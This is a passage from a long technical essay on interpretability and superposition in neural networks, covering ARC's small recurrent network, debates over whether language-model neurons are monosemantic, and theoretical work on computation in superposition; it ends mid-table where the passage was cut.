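Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on these two. Neurons 1 and 6 compute the maximum with one recent number left out, neuron 7 computes the full maximum, and all three subtract the latest number. Leaving a number out is useful because the maximum changes only if that number was the largest.

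Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to anything similar. ARC extended the idea by hand into a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy, but this network needs 22 neurons.

One reader of ARC's post went further and modelled the signals that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the rest of the network. The model is a weighted sum of the largest number so far and the second-largest (if positive), with weights that depend on the number of steps since the largest appeared. It explained 99.2% of the variance (R² = 0.992), and about 95% on some subsets of the data. It did not explain how the network tracks the second-largest number's position, which is the answer to the task.

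Keane, another reader, concentrated on position. In this account, the hidden state moves along a spiral with each step, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. A correction about a quarter of the size indicates whether the largest number in a list comes before or after the second-largest. The correction also traces a spiral and uses much of the same small subspace. Its two main directions have cosine similarities of 0.92 and 0.67 with main directions of the large spiral.

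Keane also found that removing almost any neuron hurts accuracy badly, and that the network is right every time if all inputs except the largest two are set to zero. With the order and positions of those two numbers fixed, one to three directions account for roughly 90% or more of the variation in the scores.

A commenter asked whether Keane could turn the account into an estimate of accuracy, which would require deducing such correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which ReLUs are active at each step. Once that pattern is known, the whole computation is linear. This is promising, but the pattern depends on the positions of the two numbers, and describing each case is still some way from meeting ARC's standard.

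### Too few neurons, or no list of features

The argument that spare dimensions make a network readable could be defended by saying that this network has none. The only readable solution anyone has built for its task uses 22 neurons, and the trained network has 16. This explanation fits the overlap between the two spirals and Keane's result with the zeroed inputs, which implies that the errors come from traces of the eight irrelevant numbers.

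Storage alone would not use up the network's neurons. Ten neurons could store every positive number in the list by passing each one along a chain, and the second-largest of ten numbers from a bell curve is positive about 99% of the time. Storing them this way would leave six neurons for all the comparisons, so any shortage is of nonlinear steps more than of dimensions for storage. The hand-built network shows that 22 neurons are enough for one method, but another readable method might need fewer.

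Alternatively, the network may have no list of features to separate. In the formula with an R² of 0.992, the weight on the maximum changes with the time since it appeared. The maximum therefore has no fixed direction, and the network could not give every feature its own direction in the usual sense. Related results make this plausible. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) describes recurrent networks that had to remember two inputs and report them after a delay. The networks held the inputs on a torus, a curved surface whose geometry changed during the task.

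How crowded the network is depends on how its features are described. The network has to track the largest and second-largest values and when each appeared, because a new maximum turns the old one into the runner-up. If there is a separate flag for each of ten possible positions, this takes 2 + 10 + 10 = 22 features in 16 dimensions. (The match with the 22 hand-built neurons is a coincidence.) Describing each position as an angle, with a cosine and a sine, reduces the count to 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 features, with ten dimensions left over.

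Shi and colleagues review work by Sharma and colleagues on recurrent networks that have to repeat each input after a fixed delay. Such a network must keep every combination of a feature and its age available, and the trained linear networks often arranged the ages of a single input along a spiral. Networks with a two-dimensional state maintained five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps, and one with longer delays. The spiral is the form crowding takes in these networks, but it is also a smooth curve with time as its single coordinate.

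Measuring the packing degree of the existing network would not settle this. A decoder that can recover the age of the maximum can probably also recover the flag "the maximum appeared three steps ago", so the count would depend on which of these the researcher had listed. A decoder's success would not show that the network uses either one.

Changing the width would be more informative. One could train networks with 16, 32, 64 and 128 neurons on the same lists of ten, keeping everything else fixed, and measure what share of the computation fits descriptions like those of neurons 2 and 4. If 16 neurons are too few, that share should rise with width, and the wider networks might resemble the hand-built one. If the computation is inherently continuous, the wider networks should still have spirals and age-dependent weights, with more neurons spread along the same curves.

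Wide networks can mix features by chance or because of the learning rate, so a single unreadable network would not settle the question. The experiment should therefore include several random starts and some runs that push neurons towards being monosemantic, for example with the negative biases that Jermyn and colleagues used. ARC's networks have no biases, so these would have to be added. If a wide network stayed unreadable even with this push, while performing just as well, that would be strong evidence that low superposition pressure is not enough to make a network readable.

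## Whether shared dimensions are the main obstacle in pretrained models

ARC's networks are hard to read despite being tiny. Pretrained models are enormous, and the last premise of the argument is that they are hard to read because they have more features than dimensions. For several years, the main evidence for this explanation was that their neurons looked like arbitrary mixtures of features.

The best-known example came from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a circuit in the same network where a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a rubric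 with a maximum of 14. The median score was 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. An automated project at OpenAI in the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Superposition seemed to explain all of this. If rare features share neurons, a single neuron may respond to unrelated features, so studying neurons one by one won't show how the network works. Bricken and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations and studied its dictionary directions, which were easier to interpret than the neurons, and much of the field did the same.

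### A second look at the image network

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the discoverers of the car circuit, withdrew the original interpretation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the standard examples. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now interprets the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

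If the network had stored its car feature among the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to combine those dog neurons to recover it. Cammarata looked downstream in the car circuit and found no neuron that does this, and knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. Requiring the network itself to recover the feature is stricter than Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition, which requires only that some decoder could recover it. It is also closer to what a reader of the network wants to know, because it tests what the network itself uses.

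Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the network's size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the improved version. Since both versions had the same number of neurons, a shortage of neurons is a poor explanation for the original's messy last layer. Cammarata blames the old architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and the weak tools researchers used to examine them. Similarly, Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks had readable or unreadable neurons at the same width and loss.

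### Coarser concepts or unrelated ones

Cammarata also trained versions of the image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had one neuron for many kinds of cars, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. The small versions did not combine unrelated things in one neuron.

The toy models covered so far mostly rule this outcome out because their features are independent, so treating two features as one has no benefit. The earlier calculation with two features and one dimension shows when a coarser feature is useful. Each feature is again active with probability p, but both are now active at once with probability q.

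- Storing the features in opposite directions causes errors only when both are active, and costs q/3.
- Merging them, by storing their sum and outputting half of it for each, costs p/3 − q/4.

Merging is better when q/p is above 4/7, meaning that each feature is active on more than about 57% of the inputs where the other is active. For features each active on 5% of inputs, the losses are as follows.

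| Chance that the other feature is active too | Cost of opposite directions | Cost of merging |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.0008 | 0.0160 |
| 50% | 0.0083 | 0.0104 |
| 4/7 (about 57%) | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| 90% | 0.0150 | 0.0054 |

A network without enough dimensions for every feature should therefore merge headlights with number plates, which usually appear together. Two models of car seldom appear in the same photograph, so the toy model would store them in opposite directions, but Cammarata's small networks represented both with a single neuron.

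The likely reason is that the toy model's loss penalises every error in every feature. The later layers of an image network may treat different cars in much the same way, so confusing one car with another would do little harm. If so, the toy models overstate how often a network with more features than dimensions will combine unrelated features, because they can't represent relatedness.

In the language model layer that Korznikov and colleagues narrowed, by contrast, single neurons came to serve unrelated functions. That layer had to reproduce distinctions that a wider layer already made, so it had little freedom to represent coarser concepts instead. Training models of several widths from scratch on the same text and comparing what their neurons do could show which case is typical of language.

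### Counting jobs in a language model

Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand about 2–4%. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results.

Poles come from the design of neurons in recent language models. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, called the gate and the up value. It applies SiLU, a smoothed version of ReLU, to the gate and multiplies the result by the up value to get its activation. When the gate is open, the activation can be strongly positive or negative, depending on the sign of the up value. Cammarata counts the two signs separately.

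Because of this way of counting, the 90% estimate is better evidence that people can read neurons than that each neuron holds one feature. A neuron that represents one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative has a clear meaning for each sign, but a layer of such neurons holds twice as many features as it has neurons. Storing two features in opposite directions is the simplest form of superposition in the toy models, and it is also how features collided by chance in Lecomte and colleagues' networks.

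The number also depends on how weak an activation one counts. One neuron in Cammarata's essay responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. Another responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Either neuron's responses could be counted as one job or several. Cammarata puts little weight on the exact percentage and says the essay includes it because early reviewers felt lost without one. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of strong responses were not arbitrary mixtures.

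Cammarata thinks the more important question is why things share a neuron, and attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which what a neuron detects branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic, though each step makes sense.

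Bereska and colleagues measured several effective features per neuron in Pythia-70M. Branching of this kind could also reconcile that result with the 90%, because an autoencoder may give each branch its own direction.

The two audits used different models, tools and definitions, and the older one did not count poles, so the change from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much cleaner neurons have become. Running the 2026 methods on the model from OpenAI's 2023 project would show how much of the difference comes from the networks.

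### Strong activations and computational roles

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, followed in November with tests that rely less on a person's impression. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

They first measured how many activations the model needs. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its extreme activations, which they place above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd.

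Removing weak activations makes neurons much easier to describe, because the strongest responses are usually the most coherent. By itself, this isn't evidence against superposition. In theory, sparse features are the ones that should share dimensions, and interference should appear as many weak, unwanted activations. A network in superposition that tolerates this interference well might also work without its weak activations.

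Tigges and colleagues' analysis of neurons' roles bears more directly on the question. A neuron can have the same role in texts that look unrelated, so they compared what drove the neuron each time and how its output affected later neurons. They grouped firings with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others, and the remaining neurons had only a few that mattered.

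To check the resulting descriptions, they gave them to another model as its only guide to the neuron.

1. The model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
2. It guessed the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting those guesses in place of a switched-off neuron undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo at best.
3. It wrote new passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

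The last result is impressive because a vague or accidental description would be unlikely to lead to such extreme inputs. Distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text is an easier test. For example, Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that activates for Colorado and, rarely, for tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would fail on the tornado passages, but these are so uncommon that its score would barely drop.

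That problem also affects the count of modes. Tigges and colleagues treat a neuron as close to having one function if its dominant mode accounts for nearly all of its effect. But both the count of modes and the effective features measure give the least weight to rare uses, which are where unrelated features are expected to share a neuron. Tigges and colleagues also write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

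### What a neuron adds to the stream

An MLP neuron affects the rest of the model only by adding a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used this fact to approach the question from the output side in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program.

One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Earlier research relied on automated descriptions of when neurons activate, and such a description of this neuron did not mention John.

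Shone and Dunlap read the vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a direction inside the model into the tokens it stands for. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*), which gives one linear translation per layer, though some positions contribute a lot of noise.

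With this method, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Superposition among the neurons should produce more such cases, because a neuron that helps represent two unrelated features has only one output vector for both, and that vector should read as a mixture. The low figure is therefore some of the best evidence against extensive sharing of neurons between unrelated features.

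Reading a neuron's output vectors as tokens has two limits. The neuron's positive and negative outputs can stand for different concepts without ever adding both at once, as with Cammarata's poles. The method may also miss a function that has no matching word, such as tracking how deeply a clause is nested.

The three projects might disagree about the John neuron. A reader who goes by its activating texts would list password cracking and the Gospels. Tigges and colleagues' method could assign it one mode or two, depending on whether the circuits that drive it differ enough. Shone and Dunlap count one concept. "Most neurons have one job" can therefore mean several things, and the output version is the easiest for a neuron to satisfy, because its output vector never changes.

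Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which fits the older view that facts are spread across neurons. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so this spreading did not make them unreadable.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons selected by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Selecting neurons by description should not work this well if they were arbitrary mixtures.

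### The replies

Some researchers sharply disagreed with Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Nanda also disputes the essay's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

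Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible. A label such as "Colorado" describes when a neuron matters, but not how the neuron's inputs combine to detect Colorado or how thousands of such neurons together produce an answer. ARC looks for an explanation from which one can calculate a network's accuracy, and no collection of labels provides that.

Another objection concerns the texts on which neurons are examined. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by testingthewaters (2026), raises the concern that interpretability matters most when a model does something new. Neurons could look clean on ordinary documents and behave differently elsewhere. The post proposes tests on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on "glitch" tokens that provoke odd behaviour, on system prompts and similar texts that training has emphasised, and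 on attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It also suggests that an explanation should have to predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

The post contains no experiment, but superposition theory gives its claim some support. Features can share neurons with little interference when they rarely occur together. Unusual text might combine features that rarely occur together in ordinary text, and interference would be worst in those cases. Gibberish is a particularly good test because random words could activate many unrelated features at once.

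The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), addresses the sparsity result. It repeats the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, counting the neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed more neurons per token.

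| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept is also lower than it would be for the whole model, because they left untouched a "shared expert" that processes every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, though only 12% are needed if all the neurons are ranked together. Both figures are lower than for any Gemma 3 model, so the model that Goodfire chose is unusually sparse.

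Routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert that receives only computer code can seem specific to one kind of code because it never processes other text, such as poetry. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those two models therefore came from sorting the tokens. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

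The counts from inneratom-ai show that a model can use a smaller fraction of its neurons as it grows and still take more work to read. Because inneratom-ai didn't label the neurons it counted, the counts don't show that neurons in large models are polysemantic.

### Sharing in the residual stream

Clean neurons would not mean that features have stopped sharing dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects typical transformers to have something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. The claim covers networks that are well trained and close to full capacity, since a network with room to spare has no need for compression anywhere. There are four reasons:

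1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference.
2. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
3. Correcting the resulting errors is probably not worth what it costs.
4. A method called VPD, which breaks a model's weights into simpler pieces, found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons.

VPD comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun, Linsefors and colleagues. Only the fourth reason is a direct measurement. If the MLPs have fewer separate mechanisms than neurons, the mechanisms don't need to share neurons. The strength of this evidence depends on whether VPD finds every mechanism, because a method that merges two rare mechanisms into one would also give a low count.

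Arithmetic supports the second reason. In a model whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, an MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons, 16,384, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream. At most 4,096 of those vectors can be at right angles to one another. The bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that the typical overlap between two of the vectors is at least 0.014, which is slightly below the 0.016 typical of random directions. Each additional layer adds another 16,384 vectors to the same stream.

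If neurons have distinct functions, their outputs have to overlap in the residual stream. The cleaner and more varied the neurons are, the stronger this argument becomes. Redundancy would weaken it, as in the modular addition network, where hundreds of neurons used only a few output directions.

Small overlaps also add up. Suppose 320 neurons per layer are strongly and equally active, with random output directions. After one layer, the interference when reading one more direction is about √(320/4,096), or 0.28 of the signal. If nothing erased it, it would be as large as the signal after 13 layers. A real model must therefore arrange its directions better than randomly, clear out old information, or read features from several neurons at once. This also gives some support to Linsefors' first reason, because if neurons shared features too, they would add their own interference to that of the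 stream.

Whether the neurons hold features in superposition still depends on what counts as a feature. Linsefors considers the difficulty that language models know more facts than they have neurons. Combinations of neurons could represent the facts, since a thousand neurons for different concepts form 499,500 pairs, and each pair could correspond to a fact. Shone and Dunlap's finding about facts looks much like this. If each fact counts as a feature, the features share neurons and are in superposition, but if each concept does, every neuron has just one feature. The same choice arose for the modular addition network, where the features could be 113 numbers or a few waves.

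The two descriptions are not equally useful to a reader. If each neuron's concept is recognisable, the reader can work out the fact from its parts, and the overlap is no more of an obstacle than the reuse of letters in words. Linsefors goes further and doesn't consider superposition that useful a concept in practice.

A crowded stream can still make a network hard to read because it also distorts the connections between the network's parts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* argues that even perfectly clean features can have large weights between them that serve no purpose if they communicate through a narrow stream.

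### Forcing most connections to zero

Observing finished models leaves several explanations open, so it helps to intervene during training. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on code while forcing nearly all of their weights to be zero, so each neuron could have only a few connections.

For a given task, they removed everything in the model that the task did not need. The remaining circuits were often small enough to follow by hand. One circuit determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. In this circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention head copies the kind from the opening mark to the end of the text.

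At a fixed size, models with fewer nonzero weights were easier to read but predicted text less well. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

Sparse weights should reduce how much features share dimensions. Writing a feature along an arbitrary direction in a stream of 1,000 dimensions takes 1,000 nonzero weights, and a neuron with ten nonzero weights can write to only ten axes. A penalty on nonzero weights therefore pushes features towards individual axes, where people can recognise them.

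But sparse weights would make a network easier to read even if they had no effect on sharing. Rotating the residual stream of one of these finished models, and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match, would preserve what the model computes and the angle between every pair of feature directions, so the amount of superposition would not change. But nearly every weight into and out of the stream would become nonzero, and the small circuits would grow to thousands of connections. The number of connections a reader has to follow therefore matters separately from overlap, and Gao and colleagues' training method changes both.

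### The number of parts

If the neurons of large models are mostly readable, then features sharing neurons cannot be the main reason these models are harder to read than small algorithmic networks. Other possible reasons are the crowded residual stream, the tangled weights, and the amount there is to read.

How hard a network is to understand depends on how much its neurons have in common, as well as on its size. The modular addition network has 512 neurons, but one kind of formula covers most of them, so they don't need to be described individually. A reader who understands one neuron at frequency 42 has nearly understood all the others at that frequency. Cammarata's neurons for Trump, for the *Titanic* and for "do it yourself" share no such formula, and understanding one helps little with the others.

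In the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons matter for a single token. Labelling them by hand at one minute each would take nearly 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, even if each had a single clear function. AI agents can do much of the labelling, as they did for Tigges and colleagues, but someone still has to turn the labels into an account of how the model reached its answer. The mathematics of modular addition supplied a short account for that task, but nobody knows whether an equally short one exists for most of what a language model does.

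## How computation changes when features share dimensions

The modular addition network has a short description partly because each step of its algorithm is visible in its weights. If features share dimensions, the weights can be hard to read even when the algorithm is simple. The toy models covered so far mostly store features and read them back. A working network also has to combine features into new ones, and it can compute more of these new features than it has neurons.

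### Recognising 64 people with 12 neurons

Suppose a network receives a first name and a last name and has to determine whether they belong to the same famous person. The obvious method gives each person a neuron that computes the AND of their two names as ReLU(first + last − 1), which is 1 if both names are present and 0 otherwise.

The 2026 post *Computation in Superposition* describes a hand-built network that can recognize the names of eight famous people with only six neurons. The people have no names in common, and each has a binary number from 000 to 111, which is assigned to both of their names. For each of the three digits, one neuron activates if both names have a 1 and another activates if both have a 0. The number of active neurons is therefore the number of matching digits, and subtracting 2.5 gives a score that is positive only when both names belong to the same famous person.

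| First name | Last name | Active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 101 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 101 | 100 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 101 | 010 | 0 | −2.5 |

Six binary digits and 12 neurons are enough to recognise 64 people. Each neuron helps to recognise 32 of them, so no neuron represents a single person.

The method fails if too many names are present. If the first names 101 and 010 are both present, every digit of any last name matches one of them, so the network accepts all eight last names. Computation on shared neurons, like storage, works only if few features are active at once.

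### The AND of every pair

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a more general task. A network receives m features, each on or off, with only a few on at a time, and has to make the AND of every pair available. One neuron per pair would take m(m − 1)/2 neurons. Their construction has two steps:

1. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, with weight 1 on each and a bias of −1. Its output is one less than the number of active features in its subset, or zero if none are active.
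2. To find out whether A and B are both on, average the outputs of all the neurons that read both.

For example, take 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and let each neuron read each feature with probability 0.05. A neuron then reads about 50 features, which form 1,225 of the 499,500 possible pairs, and about 25 neurons read both members of any given pair. With three features active, the average reading for "A and B" is as follows:

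| Active features | Average reading of "A and B" | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.05 | 1 |
| A, C and D | 0.10 | 0 |
| C, D and E | 0.007 | 0 |

Any one neuron can be badly wrong. If A and C are on and B is off, a neuron that reads all three still outputs 1. But because the subsets are random, only about 5% of the neurons that read A and B also read C, so C adds about 0.05 to the average.

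Larger subsets are more likely to include an unrelated active feature, while smaller ones leave too few neurons to read each pair. At an inclusion probability of 0.01, the average pair would have one neuron and more than a third of pairs would have none. Even at 0.05, a few of the half a million pairs would be misread by chance, and guaranteeing that every pair is read correctly would take more neurons.

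Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed accuracy and a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m if each input feature has its own dimension. More neurons are needed if the input features share dimensions. The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3), while one of its theorems gives √m, both ignoring logarithmic factors.

A rough calculation with random directions supports the larger figure. With m features and d neurons, each neuron takes input from about m/√d features. Each input has interference of about 1/√d, and the sum of random errors grows with the square root of their number, so the total interference is about √m/d^(3/4). This is below 1 only if d is greater than m^(2/3). For a million features, that threshold is 10,000 neurons, compared with 500 billion pairs of features.

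However, the logarithms matter a lot at realistic network sizes. The proof sets the probability of reading a feature to (log m)²/√d. For a million features, this exceeds 1, and so isn't a valid probability, unless the layer has more than about 36,000 neurons. The theorem therefore describes what happens as networks grow, but gives little information about the exact capacity of any existing layer.

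In a deep network, small errors also grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues added layers that push each reading back towards 0 or 1, so the network can carry out a long chain of logical steps on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

### Results that nobody asked for

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable without any training. Four neurons are enough to show why, if they read features A and B with the weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and then apply a ReLU.

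| Active features | Outputs of the four neurons |
|---|---|
| A and B | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| A only | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| B only | 1, 0, 1, 0 |

The first and last neurons each have two weights of the same sign. If we add their outputs, subtract the outputs of the other two neurons, and halve the result, we get 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. A random layer has all four sign patterns in roughly equal numbers for every pair of features, so the same calculation works for any pair, with some noise.

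Interpretability researchers often use linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to detect a chosen property. If a random layer makes half a million ANDs available to probes, finding one in a trained network doesn't show that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues argue that explaining much of the variance in a layer doesn't show that a direction is used either, and suggest caution about how many of the features found by sparse autoencoders a model uses. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence. Claims near the top require researchers to change the feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

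### How many neurons computing takes

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how small a network could be and still do this kind of work, and they derived a lower bound by counting. For example, if a layer's weights must specify an arbitrary reordering of a million features, they must encode one of 1,000,000! possible orders. That takes at least log₂(1,000,000!) bits, or about 18.5 million. At eight bits per weight, the layer needs about 2.3 million weights, which is a square matrix with about 1,520 rows. This limit applies to any choice of feature directions, because it depends only on how much information the weights can hold.

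The same argument applies to networks that compute the AND of each pair in any chosen list of m′ pairs. The formulas leave out constant factors. The numbers below set those factors to 1 and use base-2 logarithms, so they show only rough proportions.

| Task for m′ features | Neurons | With m′ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute each on its own neuron | m′ | 1,000,000 |
| Compute them by Adler and Shavit's construction | √m′ · log m′ | about 20,000 |
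| Compute them by any method (lower bound) | √(m′ log m′) | about 4,500 |
| Only store them | log m′ | about 20 |

The lower bound implies that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, which is about 19 million for a layer of 16,384 neurons. A layer could store a number of features exponential in its width, so counting the directions that fit in the space greatly overstates how many features the network can compute.

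This bound doesn't rule out the construction for all pairs, even though it needs so few neurons, because computing every pair is a single fixed task and the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. The averages that pick out particular pairs come after the neurons, and Hänni and colleagues don't count the weights needed for them.

Adler and Shavit's construction gives each output a random set of neurons, called an output channel, and sends both of that output's inputs to those neurons. This works well for inputs that contribute to few outputs. An input that contributes to many outputs would create noise in all of their channels, so the construction handles such inputs separately.

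The basic version allows only two active inputs, and allowing v of them multiplies the number of neurons by about v·2^v·log m. With ten active inputs, v·2^v is already 10,240, which would cancel the reduction shown in the table. Adler and Shavit acknowledge this exponential growth. Their result doesn't prove that every method needs so many neurons, but the theory is still far from covering a model with hundreds of active features.

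### Do trained networks do this?

These constructions show what weights could do, but training might not find such weights. Linsefors' doubt that neurons can tolerate the noise is one reason to check. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit looked for codes in the signs of trained weights and found output channels in small networks trained in the usual way. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), Newgas trained a one-layer network on the task with every pair and found dense circuits instead of the sparse random subsets in the theory.

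The best-known dispute concerns a network from Braun and colleagues (2025). It has 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and has to output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. A direct connection carries x to the output, so the network's 50 neurons need to supply only the ReLU. If each neuron handled one input and the network ignored the other 50, the average squared error per active input would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

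*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat et al., 2025) identifies another source of the advantage. The network writes its inputs into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along fixed random directions and reads its outputs along the same directions. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the direct connection adds small amounts of other inputs to each output. The neurons also correct for this mixing.

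Bhagat and colleagues separated the two tasks by training a simpler network on ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M sets how strongly the inputs mix. This let them vary the mixing while keeping the 100 ReLUs.

- With M set to zero, the network did no better than one that handles 50 inputs and ignores the rest.
- As they increased M from zero, the loss fell almost in a straight line, though very strong mixing raised it again.
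- When they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it, the loss at once rose to the level of the simple solution or above.

The last test counts against Braun and colleagues' suggestion that the direct connection merely helped training find a good solution, because such a solution should have survived when the mixing was removed. The neurons' weights also lay mostly in the 50 main directions of the mixing matrix. Bhagat and colleagues did not work out exactly how the network uses the mixing, but the evidence that it does is strong.

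In 2026, researchers got a network of this kind to share its neurons. They removed the direct connection, and with it the mixing, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The fourth power matters because squared error can favour getting half the outputs exactly right. Suppose a network can make errors of either 1 and 0 on two outputs, or 0.8 on both. The squares add up to 1 and 1.28, so squared error favours the first option. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so the fourth power favours the second.

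The network trained this way handled all 100 inputs about equally well. Each input strongly activated five to seven neurons, each neuron served several inputs, and the output weights read each input from the same neurons that encoded it. This arrangement resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried gave the same kind of solution.

So training can produce computation on shared neurons, but having more functions than neurons isn't enough to cause it. The loss also matters, as does whether the neurons actually compute the apparent functions. A researcher who assumed that the original network was computing 100 ReLUs would have looked for an algorithm the network didn't use.

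### Connections that serve no purpose

Sharing dimensions also affects the connections between features. Take a residual stream with two dimensions, three features written to it and three output words read from it. The feature for French text writes along (1, 0), the one for computer code along (0, 1) and the one for legal text along (0.6, 0.8). The network reads "le" along (1, 0), "return" along (0, 1) and "hereby" along (0.3, 0.4). The dot product of a feature's writing direction and a word's reading direction is the effective connection between them, called a virtual weight.

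| | "le" | "return" | "hereby" |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Computer code | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Legal text | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

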